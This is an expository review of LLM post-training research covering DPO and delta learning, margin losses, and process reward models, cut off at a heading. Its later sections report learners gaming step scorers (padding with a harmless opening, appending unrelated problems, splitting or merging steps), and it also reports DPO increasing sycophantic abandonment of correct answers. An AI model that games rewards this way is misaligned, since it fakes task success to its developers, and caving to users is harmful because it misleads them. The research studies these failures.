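For tasks with graded rewards, *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) describes a filter that discards any problem on which no attempt reaches a set standard of correctness, however much the scores vary. This stops the learner from training on score differences between answers that are all wrong. The learner can still be rewarded for lucky guesses and for wrong answers that the grader accepts, because both count as correct.

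Other safeguards seem plausible, but these studies did not test them. A developer could combine five true-or-false questions into one problem, which would cut the pass rate from guessing to about 3%. Submitting the same answer to the checker several times would expose the checker's random errors, but not its consistent ones. A developer could also drop problems that keep a high variance but never become easier with training, such as predicting a coin toss.

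## Preference pairs built from two weak answers

A difficulty filter gets its contrast from the learner's own attempts, whereas in preference tuning the teacher supplies it. Each training example is a prompt with two finished answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, and neither has to come from the learner.

The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs no separate reward model. For each pair, training adjusts the policy to reduce

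loss = −log σ(β log[P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)] − β log[P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)])

P is the probability that the current policy gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns score differences into preferences in RLHF. Each β log term acts as an answer's score, and the difference between the two terms is the margin. The constant β, often between 0.03 and 0.1, sets the scale of the scores.

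Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5. The margin is then 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1. It would also be 1 if the two log-probabilities had fallen by 5 and 15, so DPO can increase the margin while making both answers less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer tends to dominate the update, which can shift probability towards answers that are neither chosen nor rejected in the data.

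### Learning from the difference

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate the answers it is given, so training on weak answers usually makes a strong model worse. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that preference tuning can improve a model even if the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes. The model can learn which way to improve from the difference, or delta, between the chosen and rejected answers.

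The simplest test measured an answer's quality by its number of bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

After learning to prefer three headings to two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, because the pairs showed that more headings were better but not how many were too many.

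The effect on general ability was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, but fell to 63.2 when they reversed the preference labels. In another test, where all the answers came from models weaker than the one being trained, DPO raised the average to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 56.1.

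### A recipe without a strong teacher

The preference data for Tülu 3, an open model, consisted of answers from many strong models, which GPT-4o graded at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen answer and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected one. They used no judge. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks.

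| Pairs used to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Chosen model's own score | Learner's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best pair included a model, Qwen 2.5 3B, that outscored the learner on a benchmark of competition mathematics, 63.1 to 31.2. The Llama pair gives cleaner evidence that weak answers can help, because its chosen model scored 75.7 on grade-school mathematics, just below the learner's 76.0, and the learner still improved to 81.5.

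To find out how large the difference needs to be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The learner's gains rose with the average gap in grade between the two models until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Better chosen answers also helped, but only until they reached roughly the learner's own level.

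Two of the 21 datasets made the learner worse, even though the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers was positive. Both datasets paired answers from the 72B model with answers from another strong model, 32B in one case and 14B in the other. During training, the learner became less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the learner's own, because the learner is then unlearning good behaviour.

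### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. In their setting, each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle from the true direction:

accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

A learner with 80% accuracy is 36° from the true direction, and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° from it. Training moves the learner along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. The component of this movement towards the true direction is cos 54° − cos 72°, or about 0.28, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the learner.

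The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these are usually almost unrelated to the learner's errors, so brief training helps, but the benefit can be tiny. In this example, if all three models' errors are unrelated, the learner can reach only 80.2%, and prolonged training would lower it towards 57%. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of their errors cancel and the learner can reach about 87%. This may be one reason to pair models from the same family.

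Models from the same family don't necessarily make the same errors. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's score on multi-step questions fell by 1.3 points when it was trained to prefer answers from a 7B ZeroSearch model over answers from a 3B model in the same family. The paper suggests this happened because the two teachers had trained on tasks of different difficulty and adapted in different ways.

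### Olmo 3 and reasoning models

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, uses delta learning on a large scale, pairing chosen answers from Qwen3 32B with rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B. For a 7B reasoning model in development, SFT on the chosen answers lowered the benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. DPO also improved the results of later reinforcement learning, which reached 74.1 after DPO and 71.9 without it, in single runs.

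These results support learning from contrast, but they don't test whether weak answers are enough, because the chosen model was far stronger than the learner, with an average of 83.2.

For the version of *Olmo 3* that answers without lengthy reasoning, the developers first used a GPT model to judge answers from a pool of newer, better models. The resulting data was no better than their older data, probably because the rejected answers had become almost as good as the chosen ones. Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4. Delta pairs alone reached 57.6, and the two kinds of data together reached 60.4.

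Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested what reasoning models learn from such pairs. When a weak model wrote all the rejected answers, using a stronger model to write the chosen ones made little difference in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, but steadily improved results in science and code. They also built pairs from one model's answers, covering all four combinations of right and wrong for the chosen and rejected answers. Every combination raised the learner's mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right.

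Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. But preference tuning might also have produced part of the gain regardless of which answer was preferred, and these four results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Selecting pairs by reasoning quality did reduce the amount of data needed, since training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in how well each step followed from the last worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

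### The gap or the chosen answer?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answer matters much more than the gap in quality between it and the rejected answer. They trained the same Tülu model on pairs graded by a reward model and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap similar raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

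The small effect of the gap is compatible with Geng and colleagues' plateau if all the gaps in these tests were already large enough to reach it. The two groups used different scales, so their gaps can't be compared directly. They disagree about whether chosen answers above the learner's level bring much further benefit. The benchmark may explain part of this disagreement, since better chosen answers raised grade-school mathematics scores by only 0.7 to 2.8 points in Pan and colleagues' tests. Weak pairs may be enough to sharpen skills the learner already has, but a better chat style probably requires better examples.

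### Adding a margin to the loss

Basic DPO treats a slight preference like a strong one. Developers can add a graded margin, which specifies how far apart the two scores should be. Meta did this in 2023 for the reward model behind *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators rated how much better the chosen answer was, and the loss subtracted a larger number m for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected − m)

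This made the reward model more accurate on clearly different answers, but it also pushed scores towards the extremes. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) adds a similar term, the offset, to the DPO loss.

The offset changes how strongly each pair updates the policy. In DPO, the strength of the update is proportional to σ(offset − margin), where "margin" is what the policy has already learned for that pair.

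| Margin learned so far | Push with no offset | Offset 0.2 (slight preference) | Offset 2 (strong preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

For the pair described earlier, with a margin of 1, an offset of 2 makes the push 2.7 times as strong. The push falls to 0.1 at a margin of 2.2 without the offset, and at 4.2 with it. The direction of the update stays the same, so the offset moves the policy further in that direction.

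Later work looks for better ways to set the margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) takes it from a reward model, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) derives it from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. *ξ-DPO* (2026) gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates by more than a threshold, but no single setting seems to suit all data. Keeping 99.9% of pairs at full weight, instead of 95%, sharply reduced performance and led to repetitive text on a dataset with small gaps, but worked better on a dataset with large gaps.

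### Everything else the answers differ in

A label says which answer is better but not why, so the learner can pick up any regular difference between them, including length and style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature predicts the label when one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones:

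accuracy = ½ + ½ × |share of chosen answers with the feature − share of rejected answers with it|

If 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers contain bullet points, a rule based only on bullet points picks the chosen answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

DPO can also amplify small differences. Pan and colleagues show that, if the two answers are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the loss is proportional to

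starting probability × (probability under the chosen model / probability under the rejected model)^(1/β)

Suppose answers differ only in whether they use bullet points, which appear in 55% of chosen and 50% of rejected answers. With β = 0.1, a learner that starts out using bullet points in 50% of its answers would end up using them in 88%. Developers normally stop training well before this point, which limits the damage.

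The differences are large in practice. Answers from Qwen3 4B were longer than those from Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset that drew on many models and a judge. Answers from one pair of OLMo 2 models barely differed in length, but a simple classifier could still tell them apart fairly well by formatting alone, and it did so perfectly for another pair of models.

Curci and colleagues found that the judged data improved a 1B OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points on average, while data from single pairs of models lowered its score by 0.14. Policies trained on the single-pair data were much better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, which suggests they had learned shortcuts. But the judged data also had better labels, and Curci and colleagues did not remove the shortcuts directly. Geng and colleagues had earlier found that data from a single pair of Qwen models worked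 as well as a similar judged dataset for training a 7B OLMo 2 model, so the weakness of single-pair data may depend on the model being trained or on the pair.

Some differences between paired answers are not visible in the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7B Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Training on the delta pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels reduced it to 0.6%. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

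Only 11 of about 260,000 examples contained a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. The result with reversed labels is strong evidence that the contrast between the two models caused the change, even though no individual pair appeared to teach it.

### Reducing the side effects

The Olmo 3 developers limited the difference in length between the two answers in each pair to 100 tokens in the conversational part of their data for the non-reasoning model. The model's answers became much shorter. Its mathematics scores fell at first, but after reinforcement learning it performed better than a model trained without the limit.

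Using more models also helps, because their habits partly cancel out. Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, ranked by benchmark scores instead of by a judge. Compared with single pairs, this improved the average for three of four learners, and one learner's gain rose from 0.82 points to 2.00. The results were still well below those from the judged data. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3's judged pairs, which came from 23 models, increased sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did.

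A more direct approach is to edit an answer so that the pair differs in only one respect, for example by revising it after a critique. Geng and colleagues suggest inserting targeted errors into existing answers or having people lightly edit weak ones, but they tested neither. Both versions would come largely from the same model, so they should have fewer hidden differences in habits such as sycophancy. The experiment with bold headings suggests that DPO would readily learn the intended difference, and that developers would still need to keep the model from exaggerating it.

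## Process rewards that measure progress

Preference labels and outcome rewards apply to whole answers, whereas a process reward model scores each step. Its developers have to decide what the score should measure, because a step can be correct without bringing the learner any closer to the answer.

The first large process reward models measured correctness. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, all written by a version of GPT-4. They mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong final answer, because each of these contained at least one mistake the reward model had missed. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the human labellers, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them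 uniformly. The finished model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from newer exams, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues used the model only to choose among finished solutions and did not train a policy with it.

Human labels are expensive, so later researchers generated labels automatically. They had a model complete each partial solution many times, and scored the latest step by the share of completions that reached the right answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that using these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning improved accuracy by only 1–2% over outcome rewards. They argue that a step's reward should instead be how much it changes the chance of success, measured using a second policy.

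### Value and progress

Setlur and colleagues treat the problem and the steps so far as a state s, and the next step as an action a. Every policy then has three quantities:

Q(s, a) = the policy's chance of reaching the correct answer after step a

V(s) = the average of Q over the steps the policy might take from s

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The automatic labels estimated Q. The advantage A measures progress because it subtracts from Q the policy's chance of success before the step.

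The difference matters in beam search, which builds several solutions step by step and keeps only the most promising ones. Suppose the next step in one partial solution lowers its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.45, while the next step in another raises its chance from 0.2 to 0.4. If the search can keep only one, ranking by Q keeps the first, even though its latest step was a mistake. Adding half the advantage to each score gives 0.425 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the search keeps the one that is improving.

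For training, Setlur and colleagues give each step an effective reward:

Q of the learner + α × A of the prover

The prover is the second policy, and α sets how much weight its advantages get. A trained model, called a process advantage verifier, predicts these advantages, so the prover doesn't need to run during training.

The learner can't usefully be its own prover. The policy gradient depends only on the differences between the steps available in a state, and using the learner's own advantages multiplies all these differences by 1 + α, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. If two steps have success chances of 0.1 and 0.3, an α of 1 widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.4. Accurate estimates of the learner's advantages could still reduce noise in training, but they would not change the gradient's average direction.

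### A prover of the right strength

Very strong and very weak provers both give nearly every step an advantage close to zero. A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost anywhere, even after a useless or mistaken step, and a very weak one fails from almost anywhere, so a single step barely changes either prover's chance of success.

One way to adjust a prover's strength is to let the learner make K attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. Setlur and colleagues call this a best-of-K policy. With a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt, its chance of success is

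1 − (1 − Q)^K

The table shows how well different provers separate two steps from which the learner succeeds 10% and 30% of the time.

| Prover | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner itself | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 8 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

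The right K depends on the learner. If its chances of success after the two steps were 0.001 and 0.003, best-of-4 would widen the gap from 0.002 to only 0.008, while best-of-32 would widen it to 0.06. If the chances were 0.7 and 0.9, best-of-4 would shrink the gap from 0.2 to 0.008. A best-of-4 prover therefore strengthens the signal where the learner often fails and weakens it where the learner usually succeeds, which raising the learning rate alone would not do.

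Setlur and colleagues state a theorem that gives a lower bound on how much the learner improves in one small update. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's advantages over the steps the learner is likely to take, and shrinks if the prover's ranking of those steps conflicts with the learner's own advantages. This variance is close to Razin and colleagues' reward variance, applied to steps instead of whole answers. Neither the variance nor the agreement in ranking requires the prover to be better than the learner at solving problems.

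The published proof seems to lose a minus sign, however, and a direct calculation gives a stricter condition. For a very small update, the extra improvement from the prover is proportional to

α × average of (learner's advantage × prover's advantage)

over the steps the learner takes. If the prover's ranking is unrelated to the learner's, this average is zero, however widely the prover's scores vary. The prover has to agree with the learner about which steps are better, at least on the whole, and separate them more clearly. Best-of-K provers always agree with the learner in this sense, because extra attempts never reverse the order of two steps.

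Both the theorem and this calculation assume exact values of Q and A and a policy with separate parameters for every state.

### A hidden sequence

Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy task. The learner writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of fifteen and receives a reward of 1 only if its output contains a hidden sequence of five tokens, such as 3 6 0 3 5. An output with only the first four tokens of the sequence receives 0.

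The prover in this task knows the sequence. After a partial match, its strength determines how much it favours the correct next token. The learner began by imitating a policy of strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it reached 100% accuracy in 350 training iterations, and Setlur and colleagues report a tenfold gain in sample efficiency over outcome rewards alone.

Only provers with strengths from about 8 to 15 helped. Weaker ones rarely completed the sequence even when the learner had started it correctly, and stronger ones completed it almost equally often from any starting point. The experiment used nearly exact values of Q and A, so the errors of a trained verifier did not affect the comparison of provers.

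### Search and training with Gemma

For their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics. In beam search, the model proposed three next steps for each partial solution, and the search kept those with the highest effective reward under a best-of-4 prover. The baseline sampled complete solutions and used an outcome reward model to pick one.

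Search with the verifiers was 8–10% more accurate. It also matched the baseline's 128-sample accuracy with less compute, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the reduction. The abstract reports a factor of 1.5 to 5, while the detailed results report 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest. For the 9B model, search with the verifiers needed 8 times less compute than beam search that ranked steps by Q alone. This comparison is more relevant to progress rewards because both methods score individual steps.

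The strength of the prover mattered here too. For the 2B learner, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. Setlur and colleagues also used the three Gemma models as provers for one another. The 9B prover worked best for the 2B learner, and the 27B prover worked best for the 9B learner. For the 27B learner, the weaker 9B prover worked better than the 27B one, which is less surprising given that the 27B prover was the learner itself.

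Setlur and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on the 2B and 9B models, which they had first fine-tuned on the models' own correct solutions.

| Learner | Gain over the starting model | Gain over outcome rewards alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11% | more than 7% |
| Gemma 9B | 15% | more than 7% |

With progress rewards, the 2B learner reached the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times as fast, and the 9B result was similar. The original 2B model was the best prover for both learners. Both surpassed it within a few updates, but its fixed verifier kept helping them. This is stronger evidence that a weak prover can teach a better learner. It also shows how progress rewards differ from imitation, in which the teacher's ability usually limits the learner's.

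The progress rewards also seem to have encouraged exploration. Unlike an outcome reward, a progress reward can favour the good steps in a failed attempt. Given 64 or more attempts at each problem, the 2B model trained on outcome rewards solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning, probably because its attempts had become too similar. The model trained on progress rewards did not show this decline. With beam search, it also solved some problems in 16 or 32 attempts that it had failed to solve in 256 attempts before reinforcement learning.

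The sixfold saving does not include the computation needed to build the verifier. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 partial solutions and completed each one about 20 times, or about 6 million completions. The 2B model's reinforcement learning run used about 320,000 answers, in 10,000 updates with batches of 32. Completions of partial solutions are shorter than full answers, and developers can reuse a verifier, but for a single run, building the verifier could easily take more computation than it saves.

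### Rewarding a restatement of the question

The choice between Q and A mattered a great deal in training. When Setlur and colleagues added a strong prover's Q to the reward instead of its advantage, the learner began every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and restated the question. Asked how many committees of four a club of 25 members could choose, it wrote down the correct formula after restating the question, but gave the answer as 104,005 instead of 12,650. Several training runs ended in much the same way.

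Suppose the prover solves a problem 90% of the time, both before and after the learner restates it. The restatement then earns 0.9 under Q and 0 under A. The 0.9 is correct, since the prover does succeed from there 90% of the time, but it reflects the prover's ability rather than any progress by the learner.

In theory, the two rewards should lead to the same policy. If training scored every possible step in a state, adding 0.9 to every score would not change the differences between them. But real training samples only a few steps, and each time the learner tries a restatement, the positive score makes restatements more likely. The learner can settle on them before it has tried enough of the better steps. Using the advantage removes most of this effect.

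Progress rewards resemble potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress. If training instead credited each step with all the progress from there to the end of the solution, the intermediate terms would cancel and leave only the outcome. Their approach preserves the information about individual steps, but the guarantee for potential-based shaping no longer applies directly.

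### Progress in long reasoning

The Gemma models wrote solutions of at most 512 tokens. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, often switching from one approach to another. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted progress rewards to such models. The method divides the reasoning into episodes, which end where the model changes direction with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and rewards each episode for the progress it makes.

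The prover is the same model, told that time is up and it must answer immediately. If it would answer correctly 30% of the time before an episode and 50% afterwards, the episode's progress is 0.2. This is consistent with the rule against using the learner as its own prover, because a model that must answer immediately is a different policy from one that can continue reasoning.

Qu and colleagues first used this idea to examine a 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When its reasoning had more than 40 episodes, further episodes often failed to improve its accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Stopping early and taking a majority vote over several immediate answers worked better. Outcome rewards do little to discourage these unhelpful episodes if the final answer is correct.

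They then trained two smaller reasoning models. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO with outcome rewards | With progress rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues accurately describe the gains as two to three times those from outcome rewards, but this makes them sound larger than they are, since the difference is about one percentage point in each case. They attribute the small gains to the starting models, which had already been through reinforcement learning or had learned from a model that had.

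Progress rewards had a clearer effect on length. Models trained with them used tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently as those trained with GRPO, and about five times as efficiently as the starting models. Simply penalizing long answers reduced DeepScaleR's average accuracy by 3.7 points. For models that can already solve many of the problems, progress rewards may therefore be more useful for cutting wasted reasoning than for raising accuracy.

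### Implicit process rewards

The main alternative needs neither a prover nor step labels. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, or PRIME, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) derive a reward for every token from a model trained only on whether whole answers are correct. The reward has the same form as an answer's score in DPO:

token reward = β × log (probability under the reward model / probability under the reference model)

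The reward model starts as a copy of the learner. After each batch of answers, the training software adds up the token rewards in each answer and converts the total into a predicted chance that the answer is correct. It then adjusts the reward model to bring this prediction closer to the checker's result. Tokens more typical of correct answers should end up with higher rewards. The learner trains on these rewards and the outcome reward.

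The reward model comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which used it to choose among finished solutions and found that adding step-level labels did not improve results further.

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with RLOO using outcome rewards alone, starting from a 7B Qwen mathematics model. PRIME took 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, but PRIME reached the same reward in about half the time. It also improved the results of three other reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO.

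Cui and colleagues had to keep updating the reward model during training. When they froze it, it started out accurate but got steadily worse at telling the learner's correct answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy rose when they kept updating it. A reward model that started as a copy of the learner also worked much better than one they had first trained on 500,000 additional examples. As in Razin and colleagues' experiments, the most useful reward model was one suited to the learner's current answers.

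It is less clear that PRIME works by identifying good steps. In its simplest version, each token is credited with the sum of the token rewards from that point to the end. This sum equals the reward model's score for the whole answer minus its score for the text already written. The second score is the same whichever token comes next, so subtracting it affects the noise in the updates but not their average direction. When Cui and colleagues used the reward model only to reduce noise in this way, the gains were much smaller. Much of PRIME's benefit may therefore come from a graded score for the whole answer, which is more informative than "right" or "wrong" but is not really a process reward.

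The token rewards can be unreliable because the checker's verdict applies only to their total. Rewards of +5 and −3 for two halves of a solution fit the verdict as well as +1 and +1, but the first pair penalizes the second half. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) trains the running total at each point to represent the value of the solution so far, so the change in that total roughly measures progress. This method located errors better than earlier implicit reward models. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found that for agents that act over many turns, rewarding each step worked better than rewarding each token.

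### Are step rewards worth the cost?

Outcome rewards already give some information about steps. Suppose a learner writes eight answers to a problem. Four begin with step A, and three of those succeed. The other four begin with step B, and only one succeeds. On balance, GRPO's updates will make step A more likely as an opening. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that GRPO assigns credit to steps in this way whenever answers in a group share an opening. This gives little help with later steps, because long answers probably share only short openings. Still, a process reward has to improve on GRPO's credit assignment to be worthwhile.

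A process reward also has to be worth the time it adds to training. In *PRPO* (2026), using a 7B process reward model made each training step 73% longer for a 1.5B learner, even though the reward model ran on eight separate processors.

Step labels are becoming easier to obtain. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4B model to check a solution step by step and then judge whether it was correct, rewarding only the final judgement. With 3,200 labelled solutions, the model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error, ahead of much larger general models such as GPT-5.4-Instruct. But it measures only whether steps are correct, so a step that restates the question without making progress would still count as correct.

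The evidence for process rewards is stronger for search than for training. A 2025 survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, concludes that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at choosing among solutions and guiding search, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Cui and colleagues noted in 2025 that leading reasoning models still relied mainly on outcome rewards. The largest learner that Setlur, Qu or Cui and their colleagues trained by reinforcement learning had 9 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether progress rewards would help the strongest models. Learners can also game the step scores, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) had to take some of its results from the last checkpoint saved before this began.

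## What models do when trained on step scores

As with other learned rewards, a learner trained on a process reward model's scores can drift towards answers that the model rates too highly.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult US mathematics competition for school students. Step scores were the only reward. In one run, a Skywork model estimated the chance of success after each step, and the last estimate was the reward. In the other, a Qwen model looked for the first error, and the lowest step score was the reward.

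With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. The learner had started to write elaborate, flawed solutions. To measure the effect of style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its answers to problems from the 2025 exam without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that the learner had picked up a style that raised its scores. Accuracy was so low that little of the remaining gain can have come from correct mathematics.

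With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The learner's whole answer was now "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is perfect.

The learner was small, and the problems were so hard for it that it produced almost no correct answers to reinforce. Changing its style was therefore the easier way to raise the reward. Outcome rewards would probably also have taught it little, because in nearly every group of attempts, all of them would have failed. The experiment shows that learners can exploit these scorers, but not how often a stronger learner would do so on problems it can partly solve.

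### Appending, splitting and merging

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a more capable learner, a 7B Qwen mathematics model. Their scorer explains and judges each step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They trained the scorer on majority votes over 16 checks by a 32B model that had no access to the correct answers. With only the final verdict as the reward, the learner averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking its answers against the correct ones. But this worked only after the researchers restricted the format of the answers.

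Without those restrictions, the learner would answer the problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. One problem asked how many minutes a walk took, including a stop for coffee. The learner answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the scorer gave it full marks. With the step-judging scorers, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and test accuracy fell to almost zero. Rahman and colleagues then rewarded a response only if it had exactly one final answer and nothing after it.

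Another version of the reward counted the steps directly:

reward = 0.4 × share of steps marked right + 0.6 × final verdict

The learner responded by splitting its steps into smaller ones. Early in training, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps, but later it took 39 steps to reach the same correct answer. The later solution used nine steps for conversions that had previously taken two. This way of using the scorer produced the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

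The best of the four rules did not penalize steps judged right in a solution judged wrong, or reward steps judged wrong in a solution judged right. Accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. The scorer marked few steps wrong in long solutions, so the rule would remove most of the penalty for a long failed solution.

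The remaining method led the learner to merge its steps. Each of a solution's K steps earned 1/K if it was right and −1/K if it was wrong, so a fully correct solution earned 1 in total, whatever its length. But training also subtracted the average step reward from every step before adding them up. For a fully correct solution, the credit at the first step was therefore proportional to

1 − K × average step reward

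If an average of 0.05 is subtracted for each step, a solution written in one step gets 0.95 and the same solution in ten steps gets 0.5, so the learner began to put entire solutions into a single step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also subtracted an average for each step, and their learner ended up writing one very long step.

### Ways of combining step scores

The learner's best strategy depends heavily on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose a right step scores 1, a wrong step scores 0, and a harmless opening sentence counts as a right step. In the last row of the table, the developer instead adds up the changes in the chance of success. That chance starts at 0.4 and ends at 1 if the final answer is right, or at 0 if it is wrong or missing.

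| Reward | Four right steps | Three right, one wrong | The same, with each right step split into four | Harmless opening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total change in chance of success | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Summing or averaging step scores rewards a model for splitting its steps. Taking the minimum score prevents this, but it scores a harmless opening as highly as a complete solution. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that even such a tie is a problem, because a learner can then maximize its step rewards without maximizing the outcome.

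Potential-based shaping rewards changes in a potential, here the estimated chance of success. Filler doesn't change the real chance of success, so it earns no reward, but only if the estimates are accurate. The Skywork scorer's estimates exceeded 0.8 for answers that were right at most 4% of the time. A scorer must also detect when an answer has ended. If an answer stops after the harmless opening and the scorer still gives it a 0.4 chance of success, the total change is 0, which is better than the −0.4 for an honest attempt that fails.

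### Crediting the worst step

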